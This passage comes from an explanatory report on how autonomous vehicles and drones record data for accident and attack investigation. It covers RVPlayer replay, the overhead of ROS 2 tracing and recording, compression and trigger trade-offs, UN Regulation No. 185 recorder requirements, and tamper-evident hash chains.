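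The acceptable number of false alarms also depends on what the car does in response. Man and colleagues recommend sending the planning module a warning instead of having it ignore the object, since the "person" may be real. An alarm could also just trigger the recorder. If each of 36 alarms an hour saved 20 seconds of data, the car would keep 12 minutes of every hour, which may be manageable for tracks but take a lot of storage for raw images.

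### RVPlayer: rerunning an accident with one thing changed

In *RVPLAYER*, Choi, Cheng and Zhang (2022) describe a tool for investigating accidents involving drones and small ground vehicles. It deals with positioning and control rather than object recognition. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024) point out that this and similar tools mainly address drones, but the method is also relevant to perception.

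In the paper's main example, an attacker raises one control setting of a delivery drone almost tenfold. The drone flies normally for several days, during which its operators change other settings for legitimate reasons. Then it makes a sharp turn in a strong gust and crashes. RVPlayer replays the flight in simulation. The drone stays in the air if RVPlayer removes either the attacker's change or the gust and keeps the other, but it still crashes if RVPlayer removes only an unrelated change. The crash therefore required both the wrong setting and the gust.

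Open-loop replay could not answer this question, because the recorded sensor readings combine the effects of the wind with those of the motors under the wrong setting. RVPlayer therefore separates the two. A mathematical model of the drone predicts how it should accelerate given the commands to its motors, and the difference from the measured acceleration is the disturbance:

disturbance = measured acceleration − predicted acceleration.

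If the motors should accelerate the drone northwards at 2 m/s² but it accelerates at only 1.4 m/s², the disturbance is −0.6 m/s². The replay can apply this disturbance to a drone with any setting, and nobody has to measure the wind.

RVPlayer uses the same model to set how often it records disturbance values. It stores few while the drone behaves as predicted, because the replay can recalculate the motion. The recording rate rises in proportion to the prediction error and reaches its maximum at the largest error expected in normal flight. If the drone's control software runs 400 times a second, an error one tenth that size produces 40 entries a second. RVPlayer also records every change of setting, and it stores positions and raw sensor readings twice a second.

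This reduced storage by about 93 percent compared with recording everything. In the delivery example, it cut the log from 4.04 to 0.17 gigabytes a day. It added less than 8 percent to the running time, and the processor load on a real drone rose from 55.2 to 57.1 percent. A camera log would be harder to shrink this way, because no simple model can predict the image of a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van. An attacker could also keep the prediction error small enough to avoid triggering detailed recording, which would make it harder to tell when the attack began.

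### From the wreck back to the false sensor

RVPlayer first tries to reproduce the accident in simulation without changing anything. If the simulated drone crashes where the real one did, the sensor data is probably sound. RVPlayer then searches for the smallest change to the settings, disturbances or safety thresholds that prevents the crash.

If the simulated drone ends up somewhere else, a sensor probably gave false readings. The location of the wreck is then the most reliable evidence. If the drone lies, for example, 60 metres from its last recorded GPS position, RVPlayer marks GPS as false. If the two positions agree, RVPlayer accepts GPS, replays the flight using only the acceleration and rotation sensors, and checks the result against GPS. It then uses the sensors it has verified to check others, such as the barometer and compass. This stops working if too many sensors are false, in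 which case RVPlayer treats every sensor it cannot verify as suspect.

RVPlayer can also estimate when the false readings began. An attacker may shift the GPS position so gradually that the start is invisible in a plot of the true and false positions. But if the offset starts to grow at a steady rate *c*, the slope of the error jumps by *c*, and with *f* samples a second, its second derivative shows a spike of about *c* × *f*. For a drift of 0.5 metres per second and 10 samples a second, the spike is 5 m/s², while the ordinary error of the acceleration sensor may be a small fraction of that. In most of the tests on drones and ground vehicles, the estimated start was about a second late.

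### How convincing the RVPlayer results are

Choi and colleagues report that RVPlayer found the cause of all 1,194 attacks in their tests. However, 1,146 of these were the same kind of attack, in which they added false GPS signals to five recordings from cars. RVPlayer identified these attacks by comparing the GPS position with the position from lidar. The other 48 involved real or simulated drones and ground vehicles.

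In the more varied tests with altered settings, RVPlayer distinguished all 12 cases of a harmful setting from six accidents caused by strong disturbances alone. Each analysis took 74 to 178 replays and lasted from 33 minutes to about two and a half hours.

There is also good evidence that the replays resemble real flights. The researchers recorded a flight in a light breeze during which three settings changed. They then flew the route again with different combinations of those changes, five times each, and found only small differences between these flights and replays of the first one. This is a stronger test than reproducing the original flight, because it checks the replay's predictions for conditions that were not in the recording.

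Engineers can also test repairs with RVPlayer in the same way. In one case, a ground vehicle hit a dummy, but its safety software did not register the crash. After 152 replays with different thresholds, RVPlayer identified two of the software's eight conditions as the cause. The corrected thresholds might produce false alarms elsewhere, so engineers should also replay ordinary trips with them. As with any replay, the results depend on the quality of the simulator.

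RVPlayer is less successful at separating an attack from a fault. The researchers degraded the GPS signal on nine real flights to imitate the effect of tall buildings, and on five the drone went more than a metre off course. RVPlayer gave "GPS" as the cause of all five deviations, as it does when an attacker sends a false signal. The result is correct in both cases, but it doesn't show whether anyone interfered. A harmful change of setting is also ambiguous, since a careless technician could have made it. To resolve this, the log would need to include who sent the command.

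### Evidence for an attack

Both tools find contradictions that either an attack or a malfunction can cause. In Tempe, the software sometimes classified a pedestrian walking with her bicycle as a vehicle. A check like PercepGuard might well have raised an alarm even though nobody had attacked the car.

Suppose one in 1,000 serious misclassifications is caused by an attack. If PercepGuard raises an alarm for 99 percent of those and for half of the accidental ones, an alarm raises the probability that a misclassification was caused by an attack from 0.1 to only 0.2 percent. Investigators would need evidence about 1,000 times as likely after an attack as after an accidental misclassification to raise the probability from 0.1 to 50 percent.

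The investigators can first check for a malfunction. If a reference copy of the network gives the same wrong label for the recorded image, the car's hardware and its version of the software probably didn't cause the error. They can then cover a suspicious pattern in the image and run the detector again. If the label changes from "person" to "truck", and covering other areas of the same size has no effect, the pattern caused the wrong label. The pattern might still be an innocent advertisement, so someone has to find the truck and examine it.

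The location and time of errors can help distinguish attacks on sensors from other faults. A damaged GPS receiver usually causes errors wherever the vehicle goes. If several vehicles have the same error on the same street and recover when they leave, the cause is probably outside the vehicles. A tall building could also cause this pattern, but the errors would probably recur a week later. An error that affected every vehicle there on one afternoon and never returned is more suspicious, especially if the false positions formed a smooth and plausible route.

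Most of these tests require raw input. An investigator can't cover a pattern in an image that the car did not save, and a list of boxes and labels can't replace that image. RVPlayer records sensor readings before fusion for a similar reason. Suppose GPS is wrong by 10 metres, lidar positioning is correct, and the software averages them. The fused position is wrong by 5 metres, but an investigator can't tell from that position alone which sensor was wrong. If the software gives GPS almost no weight, the fused position looks normal and shows no trace of the attempted attack.

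Raw data from a single sensor may not be enough if the attack involved false lidar points or an edited video. Investigators also need data recorded by another sensor at the same moment, and assurance that nobody has altered the log. From the object list alone, they can usually establish only that an object's label didn't fit its motion.

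## What recording costs at runtime: ros2_tracing and AlphaTruck

Raw images and lidar points are often the best evidence of an attack, but they also take the most resources to record. Besides storage, recording them uses processor time, memory and network capacity that the perception pipeline needs, because the recorder usually runs on the same computers. If the recorder uses too much, it can cause the late or missing messages that engineers turned it on to investigate.

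### How a recorder interferes

| Cost | Source | Possible effect on the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Processor time | Converting, compressing and writing data | A detector finishes too late |
| Memory traffic | Copying data and holding it until the disk is ready | Other programs wait for memory or run out of it |
| Storage | Writing to a disk with limited speed and space | Unwritten data piles up in memory |
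| Network use | Sending the recorder its own copy of each message | Messages to other modules get lost |
| Added delay | Extra steps whenever a module sends or receives data | Every message arrives slightly later |
| Changed timing | Modules run at different moments or in a different order | A fault appears or disappears |

A small recording delay can have a much larger effect. In the invented record at the start, fusion used the newest camera image it had. Suppose an image normally arrives 3 milliseconds before fusion needs it, and the recorder delays it by 5 milliseconds. Fusion then uses the previous image, which is 100 milliseconds older, and in a turn that can be enough to lose the pedestrian's label again. The recorder can also hide a fault if it changes the order in which two modules run.

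### Small events at fixed points

A system can record timing with the least overhead by leaving out the data. *ros2_tracing* (Bédard, Lütkebohle and Dagenais, 2022) describes a tool that writes small events at 28 fixed points in the ROS 2 code. These tracepoints mark moments such as when a module publishes a message, when another module picks it up, and when the function that processes it starts and ends.

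Sixteen of the tracepoints run mainly at start-up and record lasting facts, such as the name of each data stream. The other 12 run during the drive, and their events can be very short. For example, a publishing event carries an identifier for the publisher, which analysis software later uses to look up the details in the start-up events.

The software reconstructs a message's path by linking the camera's publishing event to the detector's receiving event, then to the start and end of the detector's processing and the publication of its result. This is harder if a module stores incoming messages and uses them later. The tracepoints don't record which stored message a function read, so the analyst has to know the module's rule for choosing one, such as always using the latest.

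Bédard and colleagues traced a simulated driving system in which one module combined data from six streams every 100 milliseconds, but one interval lasted 107.8 milliseconds. Their trace also included operating system events, which showed that the module had waited 9.9 milliseconds for a processor because other programs were competing for it. A recording of only the messages would have shown the late result but not the wait.

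To measure the tool's overhead, the researchers sent messages between two modules for an hour per run, with tracing off and then with every tracepoint on. They used a four-core computer, messages of 1 to 256 kibibytes and rates of 100 to 2,000 messages a second. Tracing added an average of 0.0033 milliseconds per message, and half the values lay between 0.0010 and 0.0056. This is plausible, because each message passes ten tracepoints that take about 158 nanoseconds each, or 0.0016 milliseconds in total. Even at 2,000 messages a second, the measured delay adds up to less than 1 percent of one core's time. By comparison, ML-EXray's basic logging added 1.4 to 2.4 milliseconds per frame on a phone, though it also stored the network's inputs and outputs.

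However, the test conditions were favourable. The researchers gave the test program the highest priority, turned off power saving and used a version of Linux adapted for real-time work. A car's computer also runs many more modules than the two in the test. The added delay was larger at low message rates, which the researchers could not explain. They warn that the overhead may add up on very busy or weak computers, and suggest using about half the tracepoints or tracing only some modules.

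*ROSGuard* (2025) found that reading a processor's internal counters added little overhead as long as the readings were at least 500 microseconds apart. *BA-TRACE* (2026) links events from ROS 2 with those from AUTOSAR, a software standard for cars. It reports an average delay of 7.62 milliseconds for sending point clouds between the two and 0.59 milliseconds for small results and stop commands. Tracing revealed these delays but did not cause them. The point-cloud delay is more than 2,000 times the average delay that ros2_tracing added in its own test.

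Timing events cannot replace message contents. In the invented record, they could have shown that image C-88214 arrived late and that fusion ran without it. They could not have shown that the camera detector gave the pedestrian a score of 0.81, or that the lidar cluster fell outside the camera's box. Rosbag2 could have recorded both if the modules published them. But as Bédard and colleagues point out, such tools record only the messages that modules send, and no module sends one about the time it spent waiting for a processor.

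### Messages in the log that never reached the detector

Rosbag2 gets data by subscribing to it, like any other module, so the publisher sends it a separate copy. If *n* modules each receive messages of size *s*, *f* times a second, the publisher has to send

*B* = *n* × *s* × *f*.

The recorder is another subscriber, so it raises *n* by one. An uncompressed high-definition camera at ten images a second produces about 498 megabits a second, just over half of what a gigabit network can carry in practice. A detector on another computer can receive this stream. If a recorder on the detector's computer also subscribes, the total rises to 995 megabits a second, which is more than the network can carry.

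*ros2probe* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect between two laptops. One sent the other about 830 megabits a second of lidar, camera and motion data over a wired gigabit connection. The receiving program lost no messages without a recorder, but lost 75.5 percent of them when rosbag2 was recording everything. Smaller workloads caused no losses, so a recorder could seem harmless until the busiest moment of a drive. Making ROS 2 resend lost messages made things worse, because the repeats also took up capacity. In this mode, recording just one large lidar stream caused 19 percent of it to be lost.

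The recorder's copy may also differ from what the module received. When the researchers made the network drop 10 percent of packets at random, the receiving program lost 9.2 percent of messages and rosbag2 lost 11.1 percent. The log contained 91 percent of the messages that the program missed. An investigator who found an image in the log could easily conclude that the detector had received it too. This is another reason for each module to record the identifiers of the inputs it used.

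Yu and colleagues' own tool avoids both problems by copying packets as they pass through the computer's network connection. In their tests it caused no measurable extra losses, and its recordings were missing the same messages that the program lost. But it can't record data that modules on the same computer exchange through shared memory, because that data never reaches the network connection.

Additional subscribers also use processor time. In *SFG-ROS* (2026), each additional subscriber to a compressed sensor stream on the same computer used 6.5 percent of a processor core, because each one decompressed the data separately. Sharing one decoder reduced this to 1.8 percent.

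### AlphaTruck: when recording everything made sensors fail

AlphaTruck is a one-fifth-scale off-road truck that weighs 11 to 13 kilograms and drives itself at 6 to 10 metres per second. A single small computer processes all its sensor data and recalculates its path up to 50 times a second (Rana, Thorpe and colleagues, *AlphaTruck*, 2026). This leaves little capacity for anything else.

Recording every data stream overloaded the computer's memory and processors and caused sensor drivers, the programs that read the sensors, to fail. The researchers give no figures for the load or the number of failures. Their account is good evidence that recorders can disable sensors on a real vehicle, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

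An engineer who switches on full recording to find out why a lidar sometimes stops could therefore make it stop. The gap in the log would be real, but the engineer would look for its cause in the wrong place. The engineer can check for this by driving the same route with and without the recorder while the lidar's software counts sweeps, which adds almost no load.

The researchers now record only the streams that an experiment needs, which they list in a configuration file. They no longer choose the streams by hand before each run, so they are less likely to forget one. If an unexpected failure involves an unlisted stream, however, the recording won't include it. The researchers also turn off live visualisation during runs because it slowed the control software.

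A separate health check looks for corrupted data and low update rates before they disrupt a run. AlphaTruck also logs voltage, current, motor speed, temperature and radio link quality. These readings take up very little space and can point to causes outside the software, which someone with only a log of late detections might mistake for a bug in the detector. In hot weather, for example, the graphics processor slowed down enough to make navigation fail, and heat once disabled the network router.

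To diagnose a failed run, the researchers replay the log and draw each motion model's predicted path over the path the truck took. If a model is wrong, they adjust its parameters or, if it is a learned model, retrain it. They also compare the truck's estimated positions with satellite positions on a map. Much of this requires only positions, speeds and commands, so a small log may be enough, but replaying a detector would require the images.

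### How much data eight cameras produce

A colour image of 1920 by 1080 pixels takes 6.22 megabytes at three bytes per pixel. Eight cameras at ten images a second therefore produce

8 × 10 × 6.22 MB ≈ 498 MB per second,

or about 7 gigabytes in 14 seconds. A list of 100 objects at 200 bytes each, also updated ten times a second, takes 0.2 megabytes per second, about 2,500 times less.

Compression reduces the difference, but published ratios vary widely. *Are we ready for beyond-application high-volume data?* (2021) reports that lossless compression, which preserves every pixel value, saved about 75 percent in the laboratory. In *Impact of Data Compression on Downstream AI Tasks* (Zhang, Sleder and colleagues, 2026), JPEG compression reduced images to a fifth of their size while keeping them visually similar to the originals. In *Automotive DNN-Based Object Detection in the Presence of Lens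 Obstruction* (Baris, Li and colleagues, 2025), vehicle detection in clean images was stable up to a compression ratio of 70:1 with H.264, a common video format. The table applies these ratios to the eight cameras.

| Data | Per second | In 14 seconds | In an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed images | 498 MB | 7.0 GB | 1.8 TB |
| Lossless compression, 4:1 | 124 MB | 1.7 GB | 448 GB |
| Mild JPEG compression, 5:1 | 100 MB | 1.4 GB | 358 GB |
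| H.264 video, 70:1 | 7.1 MB | 100 MB | 26 GB |
| 100 object records | 0.2 MB | 2.8 MB | 0.7 GB |

Fourteen seconds of uncompressed images would fill nearly half of the 16 gigabytes of memory in one of the robot computers that Yu and colleagues tested. A ring buffer would also write 498 megabytes to memory every second, even on a trip where nothing happened. Storage can also be a bottleneck. On a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, the memory card could not keep up with 33 megabytes a second, so unwritten messages piled up in memory.

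Uploading the data also takes time. American 5G networks uploaded at less than 10 megabits a second in almost 70 percent of the measurements that Zhang and colleagues used. At 10 megabits a second, the 14 seconds of uncompressed images would take over an hour and a half to upload, the H.264 version about 80 seconds, and the object records about two seconds.

### Compression

Compression can remove details that a detector depends on. Zhang and colleagues ran a trained detector on compressed images, and its accuracy fell most for pedestrians and motorcycles. When they thinned out the lidar points, it fell most for traffic cones and pedestrians. They used only 81 samples and did not retrain the detector, so the loss may be larger or smaller elsewhere, but it makes sense that small objects are affected most.

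If the car's detector used the original images but the recorder kept compressed ones, then during replay the detector may miss a pedestrian that it found during the drive. Compression may also remove a faint adversarial pattern or the fine noise of a failing camera.

The 70:1 ratio is a poor guide when the camera itself has a problem. Baris and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 7 to 90 percent when the lens was partly blocked. This range does not separate the effects of blockage and compression, but a blocked lens may well be the fault an investigator is looking for.

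It also matters when a recording is compressed. *Learning in Orbit* (2026) reports that, in ground tests for a spacecraft experiment, compressing a 5-gigabyte recording to 4 gigabytes delayed the end of recording by about ten minutes and risked leaving the database in a state that made its data difficult to recover. The researchers therefore recorded without compression and compressed the files before sending them to Earth. A similar delay could be a problem in a car, which may lose power in a crash before the file is finished.

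### Sampling

Keeping one image in ten would reduce 498 megabytes a second to 50. This is a good way to record slow degradation, because a lens that gradually fogs up affects every image. Even one set of eight images a minute might be enough, and would take only 3 gigabytes an hour uncompressed.

Short faults are much easier to miss. In Tempe, the software changed its classification of Elaine Herzberg several times within 1.1 seconds, and a recorder that kept one object list per second would have stored only one or two of those classifications. If an attacker blurs one image in 11, a recorder that keeps every tenth image will store only a tenth of the blurred ones.

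The recorder should also sample all the sensors at the same moments. If it keeps a camera image and a lidar sweep taken half a second apart, an investigator can't use one to check the other.

### Ring buffers and triggers

A ring buffer with a trigger keeps full detail, but only for a short period. The buffer must be at least as long as any legally required recording window, but a longer buffer doesn't help if the trigger never fires.

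*From Big Data to Fast Data* (2026) distinguishes rule-based, semantic and error-based triggers. A rule-based trigger activates when a value crosses a fixed limit, as deceleration does in a crash. A semantic trigger responds to content, such as a detected cyclist. An error-based trigger compares expected with observed behaviour, for example by running a second version of the software in the background without letting it control the car.

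All of these can miss a pedestrian whom the detector never found and the car narrowly passed, because there is no impact, she isn't in the object list, and a second version of the detector may miss her too. The buffer also goes back only seconds, which is too short to capture slow degradation. If dirt builds up on a lens for three weeks before a crash, the saved images will show a dirty lens but not when it became dirty.

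New software makes triggers easier to write. In *A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection* (2026), a user describes the data in ordinary language and a language model turns the description into a trigger. Someone still has to think of the failure in advance. *A Serverless Edge-Native Data Processing Architecture for Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) proposes keeping data that is novel, uncertain or critical, which needs less foresight. But it is designed to collect training data, and an investigator also needs some data from ordinary driving. If the camera and lidar disagreed before a crash, for example, it helps to know how often they disagree when nothing goes wrong.

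### Recording more when a monitor is uncertain

A recorder can also store little most of the time and more when a monitor detects a problem, as RVPlayer does with its disturbance values. *The Smart Black Box* (2019) describes an event recorder that varies compression with the estimated value of the data. In simulation, its recordings used less memory than recordings with a fixed compression ratio and were better for reproducing the detector's results.

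*OASIS* (Wan, Park and Seok, 2026) applies a similar idea to the connection between a camera and the car's computer. The camera divides each image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and converts each block into 64 numbers, which range from coarse to fine detail. Discarding *x* of them gives a compression ratio of 64 / (64 − *x*), so discarding 48 gives 4:1. After each frame, the software adjusts *x* for the next one, based partly on the detector's average confidence. This reduced the data to a sixth on average, and performance fell by at most 1.5 percent. The researchers modelled the camera's hardware but did not build it.

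They justify using confidence by showing that it correlates almost perfectly with precision, the share of detections that are correct. But precision doesn't count the objects that the detector missed. Suppose a detector finds three parked cars with a confidence of 0.95 each and misses a pedestrian. The average is 0.95, so a recorder using it would not store more detail. If the detector had found the pedestrian with a confidence of 0.4, the average would have fallen to 0.81. The recorder could therefore store more detail for a doubtful detection but not for a complete miss, which is more dangerous.

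A monitor that compares current confidence with a recent average can also miss slow degradation, because the average falls too. And the extra recording may start in a crowded or confusing scene, when the pipeline has the least spare capacity. On a computer as heavily loaded as AlphaTruck's, the added load could make a sensor driver fail during the seconds the recorder was meant to capture.

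## What the law requires a vehicle to record: UN Regulation No. 185

Manufacturers must supply the storage and computing power for recording, while much of the benefit goes to crash victims and regulators. Left to choose, manufacturers may therefore record too little. UN Regulation No. 185 sets a minimum for vehicles with an automated driving system (ADS). Each vehicle must have a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), and Annex 8 specifies what it must record.

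The regulation is meant for vehicles like the Cruise taxi. It does not cover driver assistance, so it would not have applied to the Teslas described earlier, whose drivers had to watch the road.

### Adopted in June 2026, but not yet in force

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that writes common technical rules for vehicles, approved the text in June 2026. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the underlying agreement six months to object. If more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation fails. Otherwise it takes effect when the period ends, around 30 January 2027, except in countries that have objected or have chosen not to apply it from that date. The formal procedure for No. 185 therefore takes longer than the roughly one month that UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported for the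 rules to enter into force.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an entry in an online register of vehicle rules, shows that No. 185 covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light vehicles. It also quotes a session report in which Japan's delegate explains that the rules rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its written safety argument and its monitoring of vehicles in use. The recorder matters more under this approach because regulators will learn much of what they know about a vehicle's safety after it is on the road.

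### Events and time series

A DSSAD keeps two kinds of data. It lists time-stamped events, such as someone switching on the ADS, and it saves time series (runs of closely spaced measurements) only around a trigger such as a collision. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* gives vehicle motion and sensor information as examples of time-series data. The drafters later moved this guidance into Annex 8, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

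The Transport Research Laboratory (TRL), a British research company, did much of the preparatory work and advised the UK government on what the recorder should hold. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) summarises TRL's proposals. The events to record include requests for the user to take over, emergency manoeuvres, collisions, severe system failures, and fallbacks, in which the ADS brings the vehicle to a safer state because it can't continue normally. The recorder should also store the user's control inputs, the surroundings and the health of the system.

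Here is an invented event list from a car on a motorway.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:14:02 | User switches the ADS on |
| 08:31:40 | ADS asks the user to take over |
| 08:31:48 | ADS begins a fallback |
| 08:31:55 | User takes over |
| 08:31:56 | Collision |

Chen and Hynd write that the record can confirm whether the ADS was in control at the time of an incident. If it was, they write, the company responsible for the ADS would be legally liable in Great Britain instead of the user. In this example, the user had been in control for only one second at the moment of impact. The earlier entries show that the ADS had issued a request for help 16 seconds before the collision. An investigator would still need the time series to find out whether the car was already heading for the obstacle when the user took the wheel.

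### What starts a detailed recording

An ordinary event data recorder, which many cars already have, typically saves data only when a crash is severe enough to trigger the airbags. Chen and Hynd point out that a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist may not trigger them. TRL therefore designed the DSSAD data for a wider range of events, including near misses and fallbacks.

A more sensitive trigger also saves more recordings in which nothing significant happened. In May 2026, OICA and CLEPA, which represent vehicle manufacturers and European parts suppliers, objected to using the existing triggers for heavy vehicles. A heavy vehicle's event recorder can save data after sudden deceleration, when a safety system acts, or at the vehicle's last stop. GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) summarises the two groups' argument that none of these reliably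 indicates a crash. They considered sudden deceleration far too sensitive for a recorder that has to keep its time series for several months. They wanted to use a detected collision as the trigger, with either the airbag system or a new independent trigger as an addition.

This is a reasonable objection. A city bus that brakes hard once a day would produce about 180 recordings in six months, and if the recorder overwrites old ones, it could erase the recording of a real crash. But a collision trigger can miss a crash altogether. A lorry may hit a cyclist without a measurable jolt, and if the perception pipeline has also missed the cyclist, the recorder receives no signal that a collision has occurred.

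The European Commission proposed another trigger in November 2025, based on time to collision, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. In its simplest form, time to collision is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If a car is 30 metres behind a stationary van and approaching at 15 metres per second, the time to collision is two seconds. A trigger set at, say, 1.5 seconds would catch many near misses, but not one with a pedestrian whom the detector never found.

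### Fourteen seconds of images

The recorder must save images from 7 seconds before a trigger to 7 seconds after it, a requirement that was still unfinished in spring 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes an April correction that set this interval and made the images mandatory. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that a May amendment inserted "Mandatory" in the annex's table and removed the square brackets that marked open points. The UN working party on automated vehicles adopted this amendment and forwarded it for the June vote, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

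Seven seconds would have been long enough in Tempe, where radar first detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. In San Francisco, the taxi moved off again 1.8 seconds after hitting the pedestrian and dragged her until it finally stopped at 8.8 seconds. A recording triggered by the impact would have included images of only about five of those seven seconds. Covering the rest would have required a second recording, triggered by another event such as the wheel malfunction at 5.8 seconds.

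A longer interval would help in such cases, but it takes more storage and captures more of what bystanders were doing.

### Why images and detected objects are both needed

Regulators and industry spent more than a year discussing how the recorder should represent objects around the vehicle. GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders and Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* lists German comments on this from March 2025. In February 2026 the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK submitted a proposal on "detected objects" and the precision of the recorded data (GlobalAutoRegs, *DSSAD*, 2026).

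A detected object is the system's interpretation of its sensor data and so is weak evidence of what was on the road. Suppose a car is driving itself on a motorway at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and hits a ladder in its lane. The list of detected objects contains nothing in that lane until one second before impact. The ladder may have just fallen off a lorry, in which case the car probably had no chance to stop, or it may have been lying there all along and the detector found it too late.

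The list would be the same whether the ladder was visible on the road from 120 metres away or fell 30 metres ahead of the car, but the images would show which happened. In the first case, the car had four seconds before reaching the ladder. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 7 m/s², it needed about 79 metres to stop, so earlier detection would have prevented the crash. In the second case, the car could not have stopped in time even with a perfect detector.

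Images, in turn, don't show how the system interpreted them. If the ladder is plainly visible but the car doesn't brake, perception may have missed the ladder, or planning may have treated a detected ladder as harmless. An investigator needs the object list to tell which happened.

In Tempe, the video was misleading without the object data, and in San Francisco, the images revealed errors in the object data. A recorder that stored only one of the two types of data would have supported a wrong explanation in one of these cases.

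### Which faults the record can locate

The table applies the categories of data described above to questions that came up in earlier cases.

| Question | Data in a DSSAD that bears on it | How far it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Was the ADS driving? | Activation and takeover events | Usually settles it |
| Had a sensor reported a fault? | System health | Settles it for reported faults, but a sensor can fail silently |
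| Was the pedestrian visible? | Images | Settles it if a recorded camera faced her in good enough light |
| Did the system find her? | Detected objects | Settles it if they include her position and the time |
| Did the camera detector or fusion lose her? | Final objects and images | Narrows it down at best; each module's output is needed |
| Did fusion use an old image? | Time stamps | Settles it only if they include capture and processing times for each module |
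| Did the network score her just below its cut-off? | None | Needs scores from inside the network |
| Did someone create a false lidar object? | Images | May show an empty road, but not who or what caused the false object |

The recorder is therefore much better suited to detecting faults than to locating them. It can show that a visible pedestrian was missing from the object list, but not whether the cause was a badly trained network, a preprocessing error or a late message. Even so, this is very useful to an investigator who would otherwise depend on the manufacturer's account.

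The manufacturer's engineers could also run the same version of the detector on the saved images. If the detector misses the pedestrian again, the cause is probably in the network or its preprocessing, and a one-off timing error is less likely. The rerun is weaker evidence if the recorder compressed the images. The Commission made a separate proposal in March 2025 for end-to-end systems, which may have no object list to compare with the images.

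The law should require enough data to show that perception failed, and leave the manufacturer to find out why. Requiring every vehicle to store the internal outputs of its networks would not make sense, because the volume would be enormous and the format would differ with every design. SAE, an engineering association, proposed similar guidance for the approval process, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. Under it, if a vehicle is involved in a collision during testing, the manufacturer must analyse the root cause and, if the ADS contributed, show how it has dealt with the problem before approval. To do this, the manufacturer needs test vehicles that record much more than a DSSAD does.

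### Making later changes detectable

A recording is useful as evidence only if people can trust that nobody has edited it. The standards Chen and Hynd expect a DSSAD to meet include protection against tampering. One established method links the entries so that changing any of them leaves a visible mismatch.

The method uses a cryptographic digest, a short number calculated from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same digest, and even a tiny change in the data gives a completely different one. The recorder calculates each digest from the new entry *e* and the previous digest *d*:

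*d*ᵢ = *H*(*d*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ),

where *H* is the function that produces the digest. Every digest therefore depends on all the entries before it.

In a toy version, each entry is a number, and each digest is the remainder when 10 × (previous digest) + (entry) is divided by 97, starting from a digest of zero. Suppose someone later changes the second entry from 30 to 31.

| Entry | Original value | Original digest | Value after the change | Recalculated digest |
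|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 30 | 53 | 31 | 54 |
| 3 | 45 | 90 | 45 | 3 |

The third entry is unchanged, but its digest no longer matches. With only 97 possible digests, a forger could easily find another change that gives the original digest. A real function such as SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible digests, and nobody knows a practical way to find such a change.

A forger who can rewrite the whole file can also recalculate every digest in the chain, so the recorder signs the last digest with a private key, a secret number that should never leave a protected chip. An investigator recalculates the chain from the stored entries and checks the signature with the matching public key. Without the private key, the forger cannot produce a valid signature for the new chain.

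Digests take up very little storage. A SHA-256 digest is 32 bytes, so 14 seconds of images from one camera, at ten images a second, would need about 4.5 kilobytes of digests.

The timing of the signature is harder to get right. If the recorder signs only at the end, a crash that cuts the power may leave the chain unsigned. If it signs every second, a forger can delete everything after one of the signatures, and the shorter chain will still pass the check. Requiring a signed closing entry would reveal the deletion, but the recorder may lose power before it can write one. Sending the latest digest to an independent party soon after the crash protects the record better, if the vehicle still has a connection.

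Even an unbroken, signed chain proves only that the entries have not changed since the recorder wrote them. If a detector labelled a truck "person", or an attacker made the lidar register false points, the chain will preserve the error. It also can't show events that the software never recorded.

Whoever controls the private key, who may well be the manufacturer, could sign a second, false chain. A digest held by an independent party would expose the substitution. In Key Largo, such a digest could also have proved that a recording had existed, even after the car and the server had deleted their copies, although it could not have restored the contents. Signing the data would not have made Cruise's staff tell regulators about the dragging.

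A recorder can hold a valid copy of an image that never reached the detector, as the experiments with rosbag2 showed. To confirm which images arrived, the detector can sign the digest of each image it receives and return the signed digest to the camera module. The log then holds evidence from both modules, so neither can later change the record on its own. But two modules on the same compromised computer could still produce a consistent false record, and signing every message adds to the system's load.

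### Who may read the data

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the data must be readily available through an electronic interface that follows a publicly available standard, whether the manufacturer stores it in the vehicle or elsewhere. This would remove one of the obstacles in the Key Largo case, where the plaintiffs needed a specialist to copy memory chips because only Tesla had the tools to read its format. Investigators would still need legal permission to read the data, and national law mostly decides who gets that permission.

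Vehicle users can see some of the data. The vehicle's display must show when the ADS was switched on and off, though data protection rules may restrict access to the exact times. Someone accused of causing a crash could use this information to show that the ADS was driving, but it could also let one member of a household check when another used the car.

Ordinary event recorders avoid much of this problem by recording less. Under *UN Regulation No 160* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021), their data excludes the vehicle's identification number, its location, information about the driver, and the date and time. A recorder for automated driving would be much less useful without the time, because investigators need it to compare the recording with phone records, traffic lights or another vehicle's log. Images are even more intrusive, since they may show the faces and number plates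 of people who weren't involved in the crash.

A trigger limits this intrusion because the recorder saves 14 seconds of images around an event instead of the whole journey. A more sensitive trigger weakens this protection, which is a second argument against saving images every time a bus brakes hard.

American manufacturers are worried about lawsuits. In its comments on a parallel UN rule, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) told NHTSA that recorder data, safety documents and incident reports would together create an extensive body of evidence. It argued that the drafters had not considered that each side in an American lawsuit can demand relevant material from the other. It asked for protection of trade secrets and for limits on the use of internal safety analyses as admissions in court. It also noted that state laws on biometric data, such as those in Illinois and Texas, could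 affect systems that track a driver's gaze.

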